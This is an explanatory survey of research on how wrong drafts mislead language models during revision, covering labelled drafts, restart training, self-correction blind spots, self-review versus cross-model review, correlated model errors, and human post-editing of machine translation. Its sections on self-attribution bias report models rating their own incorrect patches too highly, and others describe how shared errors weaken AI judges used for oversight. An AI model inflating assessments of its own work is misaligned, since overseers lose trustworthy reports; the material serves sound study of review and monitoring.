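An operator who knows that a draft is wrong can tell the model so. Cheng and colleagues had found that wrong drafts lower accuracy. They repeated their test with a prompt that called the draft "INCORRECT" throughout and told the model not to copy the draft's final answer. They left the other instructions much the same.

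The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the HMMT 2025 problems. The last column comes from a separate analysis of the unlabelled drafts and covers only runs in which the model itself declared the draft incorrect.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft with label | Model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
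| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 51.4 |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1 | 54.2 | 59.2 | 72.1 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 85.7 |

When the draft was labelled as wrong, the two Nemotron models came within four points of their scores without a draft. Qwen3-32B recovered about half of its loss, while GPT-OSS-20B remained more than 30 points below its score without a draft. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it on all four mathematics competitions. On AIME 2024, it scored 43.8% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 25.0% with a labelled one. The reason is unclear, but one guess is that the model may have put less effort into finding the mistake because the draft was already labelled as wrong.

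On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, five of the six models did better with a wrong draft that was labelled as wrong than with no draft. Nemotron-32B rose from 67.2% to 80.3%. The label gives away part of the answer by ruling out one option, probably a tempting one, since a strong model had chosen it. The label also rules out an option on the science questions of GPQA, but no model beat its score without a draft there.

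Labelling a draft as wrong also did not stop new answers from resembling it. In the Game of 24, expressions that models wrote after seeing a labelled draft were still closer to it in edit distance than expressions they wrote without seeing it. But GPT-OSS-20B solved 74.4% of these puzzles with a labelled draft, compared with 78.3% with no draft and 41.6% with an unlabelled one. Its answers could evidently resemble a draft with little loss of accuracy, so edit distance is a poor measure of how much a draft harms accuracy.

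### Errors that the model found itself

A label marks the draft as wrong but doesn't identify the mistake. A model that finds the mistake itself should revise better, and Nemotron seems to. When Nemotron-32B rejected the draft, it scored 85.7% on HMMT 2025, five points above its score without a draft. But GPT-OSS-20B scored 33.9% when it rejected the draft, compared with 57.2% on the same problems without one.

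Cheng and colleagues warn that this analysis is selective. They chose the runs after the fact, and a model is more likely to spot an error when the problem is easy for it or when its reasoning happens to be going well. Suppose a model without a draft solves an easy problem in 90% of runs and a hard one in 10%, an average of 50%. Suppose also that, given a wrong draft, it notices the error in 90% of runs on the easy problem and 10% on the hard one, and that the draft has no influence once the model has noticed. Nine in ten of the runs where it notices come from the easy problem. If each run counts equally, the success rate among them is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Because this is well above 50%, the draft would appear to have helped, even though it had no influence on those runs.

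The selection favours recovery, so the evidence that Nemotron recovers is less convincing than it appears. GPT-OSS-20B's failure to recover is more convincing, because it stayed far below its normal score even in its better runs. The labelled drafts are the fairer test because they involve no selection. Nemotron-32B fell about three points short of full recovery on those drafts, whereas it exceeded full recovery by five points in the selected runs.

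The formula allows a rough comparison of the two failures. Dividing the second column of scores by the last gives *d*, which is about 0.76 for Nemotron-32B and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B. On these figures, Nemotron's whole loss came from failing to notice errors. GPT-OSS-20B would have gained 13 points by noticing every error, but would still have been about 25 points short. The selection inflates *s*, so the true values of *d* are probably somewhat higher.

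In the Game of 24, however, GPT-OSS-20B scored 79.0% in the runs where it rejected the draft, the same as without a draft. The instruction to check the draft caused some of its trouble with mathematics. When the researchers removed that instruction but kept the wrong draft, its score on HMMT 2025 rose from 20.5% to 42.3%, and its scores on the other three competitions also more than doubled. Writing out a verification makes the response longer, which may have left this model less room to solve the problem. That would be a scaffold effect of the kind Ning and colleagues measured. But removing the instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's score on GPQA from 34.2% to 22.7%.

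### Cleaning the draft before using it

If a model can't ignore a bad draft, an operator might improve the draft before the model works from it. Cheng and colleagues tried two procedures. In the simpler one, which they call revising:

1. The model receives the problem and the draft, and rewrites the draft to fix its mistakes.
2. It receives the problem and the rewritten draft, and writes a new solution.

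The other procedure, filtering, begins without the draft:

1. The model receives only the problem and writes a short plan, with no calculations and no answer.
2. It receives the problem, the plan and the draft, and copies out only the steps that are correct and fit the plan.
3. It receives the problem and those steps, and writes a new solution.

Neither procedure's last step includes an instruction to check the draft, so the fair baseline is the model's accuracy when it gets a wrong draft and no such instruction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

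| Task and model | No draft | Wrong draft | Rewritten | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| HMMT 2025, Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| HMMT 2025, Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |
| GPQA, Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 68.5 |

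Rewriting worked fairly well on mathematics and poorly on the science questions. This makes sense because the model rewrites with the wrong draft in view, and a misconception that survives the rewrite looks more credible in the last step. On GPQA, filtering brought all three models close to or above their scores without a draft, probably because the plan gives the model a standard that the draft hasn't influenced.

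The results still give an operator little reason to filter a draft known to be wrong. Filtering takes three calls to the model, while a fresh start takes one. The researchers didn't test the natural alternative, which is to make three fresh attempts and take a vote. Filtering would be more useful when nobody knows whether the draft is right, since it might keep the good steps of a right draft, but the researchers tested it only on wrong drafts.

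### Training a model to restart

A developer can also train the model to abandon a draft once it has found an error. Cheng and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, the most affected model. They collected 40,000 mathematics problems and had several open-weight models write solutions. A program compared these solutions with the known answers. GPT-OSS-20B then checked the drafts, and the researchers kept only the checks with the correct verdict.

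The researchers built each training example for a wrong draft from three parts: the model's check of the draft, a sentence saying that the draft is incorrect and the problem needs rethinking, and reasoning that the same model had produced when it solved the problem without any draft. That reasoning therefore never mentions the draft. For a right draft, the check leads straight to the draft's own answer. The researchers trained the model on 40,000 examples of each sort so that it would learn to restart after an error rather than ignore all drafts.

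The table gives GPT-OSS-20B's scores before and after training. The scores without a draft are from before training.

| Competition | No draft | Wrong draft | Right draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 → 40.6 | 73.1 → 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 → 20.7 | 73.6 → 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 → 19.2 | 70.3 → 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 21.2 → 27.8 | 76.8 → 49.1 |

On AIME 2024, training recovered about two thirds of the loss from a wrong draft, but it recovered much less on the other competitions. It still beat ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. That method reached 22.5% on AIME 2024 and did no better than restart training on any of the competitions.

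But training also lowered the model's score by 22 to 28 points when the draft was right. Before training, a right draft raised the score well above what the model achieved alone. Afterwards, most of that benefit disappeared, even though half of the training examples had shown the model reusing a right draft. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the trained model may have become too ready to discard good material or put too much effort into checking.

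On AIME 2024, the trained model beats the untrained one if fewer than about 51% of drafts are correct. On the other three competitions, the threshold is between 7% and 19%. On three of the four competitions, the untrained model scored higher without a draft than the trained model did with a correct one. Cheng and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and as it stands, an operator would do better in most cases to use the untrained model without a draft.

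### Past mistakes in a long task

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It found that a model's past errors make new ones more likely, but that the effect disappears in models trained to reason before answering.

The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the right totals after those two words are 88 and 57. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. The researchers counted a turn as right if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one slip didn't automatically spoil every later turn.

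Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect, so the length of the conversation did not explain their decline. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*, and larger models were no less prone to it. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

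When the researchers ran Qwen3 models with extended reasoning on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same regardless of the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with extended reasoning, and wrong drafts usually lowered their accuracy a good deal. The difference between the two results must therefore come mainly from the tasks. In the running-total task, the earlier answers are bare numbers. The model needs at most the latest one, and its reasoning did not refer back to them. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the draft is a complete argument about the question the model has to answer. The prompt requires the model to begin by reading the draft step by step, so the model can hardly leave it out of its reasoning.

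Sinha and colleagues also removed the reasoning from earlier turns and left only the answers in the history, which is how these models normally run. This may explain part of the recovery. When they prompted Gemma 3 models, which lack the recovered models' special training, to reason step by step, they had to keep the earlier reasoning in the history because the models otherwise stopped reasoning after a few turns. Self-conditioning persisted when that reasoning contained planted errors. The evidence therefore doesn't show that thinking before answering is enough by itself, because the models that recovered also had special training and a cleaner history.

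Asking models to check their work was again a weak remedy. The researchers told models to verify their previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models improved in early turns but filled their context sooner and then collapsed. Qwen3 models with extended reasoning barely changed, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on anything older.

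Giving a model the correct answer can work when only warning it about an error does not. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning, process a long list of records and number each one. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of its answers, about 100 steps in, making the number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. This was reasonable, since the task was to add one to the last number and Serval had not told the model that the number was wrong. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

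In a harder version, irrelevant text before every record caused numbering errors in 15 of 20 runs. A reminder of the correct count before every message prevented them. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 5 never returned to the right count, 1 returned only briefly, 4 recovered and later relapsed, 4 stayed right to the end, and 1 had too few steps left to judge. The wrong numbers were still in the history, and the model could easily return to them after one correction. A reviewer's single comment on a draft may lose its effect in the same way during a long revision, but Serval's task is far simpler than revising a document and the model is small.

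### Longer reasoning and a misleading number

If deliberation frees a model from its context, more deliberation should free it further. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on six biases known from psychology, including anchoring. The anchoring questions asked for managerial decisions on a numbered scale. Each question had one version with an irrelevant number and one without. Seven models from four families answered every version ten times, and Kraishan varied the limit on how long the reasoning models could think.

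The irrelevant number moved the average answer towards itself by about 16% of the scale, and it did so in every model. Longer reasoning did not reliably weaken this effect, and the reasoning models were no less biased overall than comparable models without extended reasoning.

The test covered a narrower range of reasoning than its limits allowed. They ran up to 8,192 tokens, but Kraishan found that the models seldom used close to that many. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 600 at the highest limit. GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every limit above zero, so for that model the experiment only compared some reasoning with none. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned for longer, averaging up to about 3,400 tokens on some questions, but did not follow the limits. The test also had only five anchoring questions, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

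One added instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering, reduced anchoring on all five questions. The reduction was about a tenth of the effect and fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The labels on wrong drafts often removed much more of the harm, but they explicitly identified the draft as wrong, whereas this instruction only made the model repeat the number.

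These results conflict less with the running total than they seem to. A model can calculate the total, and an irrelevant number plays no part in the calculation. There is no such procedure for a managerial estimate, so extra reasoning gives the model more time to weigh considerations but no way to discover that the anchor is one of them. A hard mathematics problem probably falls between the two. The model can verify each step, but it must first choose an approach, and a draft can influence that choice.

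### What researchers have located inside models

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model that rejects a draft is still using it. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) examined the internal processing of four small models, two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as they responded to irrelevant numbers. The models were given 100 factual questions, each with nine possible answers. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine, and the sentence contained either a number or a row of Xs. For one question, the right answer was 27 days and the misleading numbers were 15 and 49.

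A model gives every possible answer a score before turning the scores into probabilities. The researchers measured

*m* = score of the right answer − score of the answer that matches the anchor,

which falls when the anchor becomes more tempting. They then estimated how much each internal component, and each connection between components, contributed to the fall. To test the estimates, they kept the highest-ranked parts as they were in the run without a number, replaced everything else with its state from the run with one, and checked how far *m* recovered.

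Connections explained the effect much better than components did. On a summary score where 1 means that even a small selection restores *m* completely, the best method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, and the better method for ranking components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. This is evidence against a single faulty part that a developer could switch off. Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, and the connections found for one worked almost as well for the other. These connections were in the middle and later layers of Qwen and in earlier layers of Llama. Training a model to follow instructions changed which connections mattered most, so a repair to one version might not work in the next.

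Number anchoring is only a limited proxy for a draft's influence on a reviser. The slot-machine number is irrelevant by design, so a model loses nothing by ignoring it. A draft is relevant even when it is wrong, and the connections that carry its mistakes may also carry its sound steps. If so, blocking them would have the same drawback as restart training. The models in this study also answered with a single letter, whereas a reviser writes thousands of tokens and reads its own criticism of the draft while writing.

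An earlier result that Owusu and colleagues cite may carry over more readily to revision. Owusu and Feldman found that models resist anchors when they are confident, even if they are wrong, and give way when they are unconfident, even if they would have been accurate. If that holds for drafts, a draft would influence a reviser most on problems where the reviser is least sure of its own answer. Nobody in these studies traced which connections matter when a model has just declared a draft incorrect. The Game of 24 would be a good test case, since its answers are short and models' revisions still resemble drafts they have rejected.

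## Whether it matters who wrote the draft and where it is reviewed

A model that has just written the nurses' program can review it in the same conversation, or the user can paste the program into a new conversation or give it to a different model. The reviewer sees the same flawed draft in all three cases. The cases differ in whether the draft appears as the reviewer's own earlier output, whether the conversation that produced it is still in context, and whether the reviewer had the same training as the writer.

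### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. In the first case, for example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model continues a reply of its own that already begins with the answer 3. In the second, the user's message contains the wrong answer and the model starts a new reply. The test used 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems with a planted mistake, and 448 solutions in which a model had made a real mistake.

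Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error, but only 15% of the time after the same error in its own reply, has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models corrected the same errors when they came from the user.

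Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy with extended reasoning off from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% the model reached with reasoning on.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People mostly publish finished text, so the data rarely shows a writer making a mistake, noticing it and correcting it. In five common collections of training conversations, the typical example contained no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections of reasoning written by models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning traces are also much longer, which must account for some of the gap. On this view, a model that has just written an error continues as if the error were correct because that is what usually follows in its training data, and the word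 "wait" makes a correction the likely continuation.

The effect of further training supports this. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the blind spot on the altered school problems fell from 97% to 35%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot to begin with, so the headline figure is weak evidence about current models that reason before answering.

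The figure also depends on planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. That is a lower bound on how many they could have caught, but it suggests that moving a draft out of the model's own reply leaves most natural errors in place. The benchmark also measures whether a model interrupts itself without being asked for a review, whereas a user who types "check this" has already started a new turn.

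### Reviewing in a new session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the advice to copy a draft into a new conversation before asking for a review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in total. For instance, a program for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day. The same model reviewed every document three times under each of four conditions.

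In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. All figures are percentages.

| Where the review took place | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | Document only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | Whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
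| New session | Document and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The last row controls for reviewing twice. If a new session helped only because the model reviewed the draft again, a second review in the same session should have helped too. It did not, and it scored significantly worse than the review in a new session (*p* = 0.004).

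The difference between the first two rows, the comparison most users care about, could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). The paper's first version claimed an advantage for the new session. Song later excluded one run of the single same-session review because its records could not be verified, and the advantage over that condition was no longer statistically significant. The new session with only the document came first in one of the three runs. A new session that included the original request did no better than staying in the old one, which is hard to explain if leaving the conversation is what matters.

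The results are harder to interpret because the model reviewed in English in new sessions and in Korean in the old ones, while the program that matched findings to planted errors looked for Korean keywords. The program could also credit a finding just for naming the right line. Song's data support a narrow recommendation that any second review be held in a new session.

### Accepting a correction

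A model might reject a correction to its own draft even when someone else has found the error. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with four models from different families, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model wrote drafts for prompts with simple formal requirements, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. When a draft broke a requirement, the researchers prepared one small edit to fix it. The model that had written the draft decided whether to accept the edit within its original conversation, and a model from another family also decided whether to accept it, but in a new conversation.

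Across 85 drafts, the writers rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and the outsiders rejected 20.4%. Attachment to their own text would have led the writers to reject more than the outsiders. The difference, writers minus outsiders, is −5.1 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the result is consistent with no difference.

A fixed program checked whether each draft broke a requirement and whether each edit fixed it. A program that checks for capital letters, for example, gives the same result whoever wrote the text. This avoids a circular problem in studies where another model decides what counts as an improvement. If models favour their own wording, or wording like it, a judging model with the same bias will mislabel some edits and distort what the study is measuring.

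The drawback is that the task is narrow. The model is given the edit, so it never has to find the error, and one small change is enough to meet each requirement. An edit that small could not replace clock times with full dates in the nurses' program. The checking program also tests only the listed requirements. One writer rejected an edit because it broke a limerick's rhyme scheme, which seems reasonable.

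The comparison with outsiders is a weaker point in the design. Writers in all four families rejected 14% to 18% of edits, but outsiders rejected anywhere from 9% to 44%, depending on which models judged which drafts. Outsiders who rejected many edits could have hidden some of the writers' attachment to their own drafts. Guey and Bougault say they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, and they did not test the strongest models.

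A model's attachment to its own work is easier to find where quality is a matter of judgement. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank medical conversations. As a group, they ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did. But Claude Opus scored its own work more harshly than the outside judges did, so the bias isn't universal.

### Attachment, position or leftover reasoning

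Three things could explain why a model reviews its own work poorly. The model may favour text it wrote. It may treat anything in its own turn as settled, whoever wrote it. Or the reasoning behind the draft may still be in context and lead the model to the same conclusion again.

Tsui's benchmark isolates the effect of where an error appears better than the effect of who wrote it, because the tested model did not write the planted errors. It can't fully separate the effect of whose turn the error is in from the effect of whether the model is starting a new reply.

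In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other runs, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the claim raised the model's rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points.

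Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, so repetition alone explains little of the benefit. For Qwen2.5-72B, a plain label such as "NOTE:" raised the rate from 16.7% to 36.7%, and the memory block raised it to 70%. Part of the benefit therefore came from setting the claim apart, and part from the role. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors were much less effective.

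However, final answers barely changed, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. The omission matters to someone who will keep the earlier text, though not to someone who needs only the answer. Each setting had just 30 problems, chosen because the model had left the error uncorrected when nobody asked for an audit.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, separately varied who wrote the draft and where it was reviewed. GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct. The projects' tests then showed which patches were correct. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

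GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when they were in its own previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in one reply. Its ratings rose most for bad patches. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 when rating GPT-5's patches, even when they appeared as Claude's own previous turn. Across other pairs of models, the bias was also strongest when a model rated its own work.

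Neither authorship nor position was enough by itself to make a model judge patches badly here. GPT-5 judged its own patches well in a new conversation, and Claude judged someone else's patches well in its own turn. Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect. In a related test of security ratings, different statements about authorship usually moved a model's average by less than half a point out of ten. A belief about authorship is therefore a poor explanation, but a model may still respond differently to text in its own turn when it would have written the same thing.

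Leftover reasoning has the weakest support of the three. Khullar and colleagues found the bias in reasoning models even though the earlier reasoning had been removed from the conversation, so the bias doesn't depend on it. Song removed the earlier conversation and found no reliable advantage over a single review with it in place. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that earlier replies can mislead a model. In 150 real conversations, a model used as a classifier labeled about 14% of turns as relying too heavily on the assistant's past replies. In one case, a user moved a story to a new location and the model confused it with the old one. These were ordinary chats, not reviews. A direct test would leave the draft in the model's own turn, delete only the reasoning behind it, and then ask for a review.

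A user can act without settling the question, because starting a new conversation removes both the position and the leftover reasoning. But the draft itself is still in the context, so a new conversation doesn't remove the contextual drag that Cheng and colleagues found.

### Giving the draft to another model

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's programs for 116 competitive programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and saw only the problem and the draft, so a model reviewing its own program did not see the earlier conversation. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

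| Writer | Draft alone | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it repaired 21 of the 33 wrong ones and spoiled 6 of the 83 right ones. Claude, reviewing the same drafts, repaired 26 and spoiled 5. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 and spoiled 13, so a different reviewer did more harm than the writer reviewing its own work. Nobody tested GPT-5.5 with an empty draft for comparison, so some of its gain on its own drafts may come from the review prompt, as in the tests by Ning and colleagues.

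Someone with access to both models would do better to have Claude solve the problems alone. It solved 91.4% of them that way, at an average cost of $0.23 each. When it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it solved 89.7% at $0.44 each.

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) helps explain why a capable reviewer can do worse than it does alone. Working alone, the reviewer had correctly answered 421 questions that the writer of the draft got wrong. It kept 61% of these right answers when it reviewed the other model's solutions, and 96% when it reviewed its own. The prompt included an instruction to retain a correct draft, which might have encouraged the reviewer to defer, but with a new prompt it kept only 55%. Another model's draft thus introduces errors that the reviewer would not have made itself. This is also a risk when models revise each other's work, which mostly went badly for the film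 ratings in the study by Tao and colleagues.

A reviewer that only accepts or rejects answers, and leaves any new attempt to the writer, avoids part of this problem. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models in this role on nine sets of problems. They measured

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right).

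If 60% of a model's answers are right and 75% of those that pass the check are right, a user who discards rejected answers and tries again until one passes can expect to gain at most 15 percentage points in accuracy.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model from a different family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The checker received only the problem and the answer, so earlier conversation can't explain these results. Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking also adds little because recent models already check their work within their solutions, which leaves less for a separate check to find. Qwen3 models did this in 96% of their solutions.

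### Errors that models share

A model reviewing a draft in a new session has a different context but the same training, so it will probably still fail to flag a choice such as storing shifts as clock times. A model from another company may have learned from much the same public code.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure this. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for that:

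similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. If two such models each got 80% of four-option questions right, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement would be 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also captures how confident they are.

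Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models judge answers without seeing the official solutions, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Both results are correlations. The models are now old, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few ways to be wrong.

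*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base design. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events lead all forecasters to make errors, but that applies to people too.

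Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced less than one. Some of those items may have had a doubtful official answer.

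Adding a reviewer from a different model still helps find more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 Korean documents to reviewers from other developers. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Separate reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, and reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. Claude's findings in a new session overlapped with those from its original session by about 60%, so changing the session did not reduce the overlap as changing the model did.

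GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. It found 64 errors to Claude's 56 in the runs that Song paired, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one review from each model. Together, the two models caught 85 of the 150 errors, compared with about 96 if they had found errors independently.

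## People who edit machine translations and machine-made labels

A person may be a better check on a model's draft than a second model, because models share many of their errors. Translators have done this kind of checking the longest. In *post-editing*, a translator corrects a machine translation instead of translating from the source, and the industry was holding conferences on it by 1981.

People edit machine translations mainly because it costs less than translating from scratch. *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) estimated that translating three decades of papers from one computing conference into one other language would cost $2.2 million, at 15 cents a word. A machine can translate the same papers for almost nothing, and correcting its output usually takes less time than translating them by hand. The cost analysis in *Beyond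 Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) assumes that editing costs about 60% as much as translating.

In early trials at Autodesk and Tilde, translators who edited machine output worked faster, but they made fewer errors at Autodesk and more at Tilde. Green and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. Professionals translated four Wikipedia passages, 27 sentences in all, from English into Arabic, French or German. They translated two passages unaided. For the other two, the text box already contained Google's translation, which they could edit or delete.

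Editing was faster and, to the researchers' surprise, produced better translations in all three languages. Crowdworkers ranked the results one sentence at a time, so the rankings don't measure whether the sentences worked together as a text. Google's version also influenced the translators' own, although they still produced new translations. In one sentence, Google had rendered "train of thought" with the French word for a railway train. The editor replaced that word with *fil* ("thread"), the usual French idiom, and made the subject plural, but kept the rest of the sentence.

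Later studies mostly confirm that editing saves time. In *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), 18 professionals translated the same English documents into six languages, including Dutch and Vietnamese. Editing was consistently faster than translating from scratch, but the time saved varied widely between languages and translation systems.

### Traces of the machine in edited text

If machine drafts influence translators, edited translations should differ as a group from unaided ones. Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017) named this expected difference *post-editese* in *Translationese and Post-editese*.

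In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) looked for three signs of post-editese in edited machine translations: simplification (plainer, less varied text), normalisation (more standard text) and interference (features carried over from the source language). Toral made six comparisons with unaided translations, using news and subtitles.

One measure of simplification is the *type–token ratio*, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dog chased the cat" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8. The edited translations had a lower ratio than the unaided ones in all six comparisons, by 1.2% to 4.8%, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Unedited machine translations had a lower ratio still, by 2.9% to 10.9%. In the five comparisons where editors worked from those same systems' output, they restored 30% to 81% of the missing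 variety. The edited texts also followed the source language's typical order of nouns, verbs and other word classes more closely than the unaided ones.

Five of the six comparisons aren't quite fair. Professionals edited the machine-translated subtitles, but volunteers did the translations from scratch. In one of the two news collections, the unaided translators worked from a Czech original rather than the text the machines translated. The remaining comparison, of Chinese news translated into English, has neither problem, and it showed the largest drop in variety. Lower variety isn't necessarily a flaw, though. Someone ordering a translated technical manual will want each part to have the same name throughout.

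Other researchers have found no difference between edited machine translations and unaided ones. Daems and colleagues collected 87 edited and 87 unaided Dutch translations of short newspaper articles, and the two groups did not differ significantly in errors. They then showed pairs of the best versions to 174 students and staff of a translation department and asked which texts were post-edited. The readers labelled both texts correctly in just under 30% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers. They labelled about half of the individual texts correctly. Toral reports that a classifier with 55 linguistic features couldn't separate the two groups either. Castilho, Resende and Mitkov (2019), in *What Influences the Features of Post-Editese?*, describe the results of searches for such differences as mixed.

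These findings are compatible. In an article with 100 different words, a 2% loss of variety amounts to two words, which no reader would notice, but the loss can show up across hundreds of sentences. The Dutch editors had also made an average of 58 edits per 100 words in the versions that readers saw, so less of the machine's text was left to detect.

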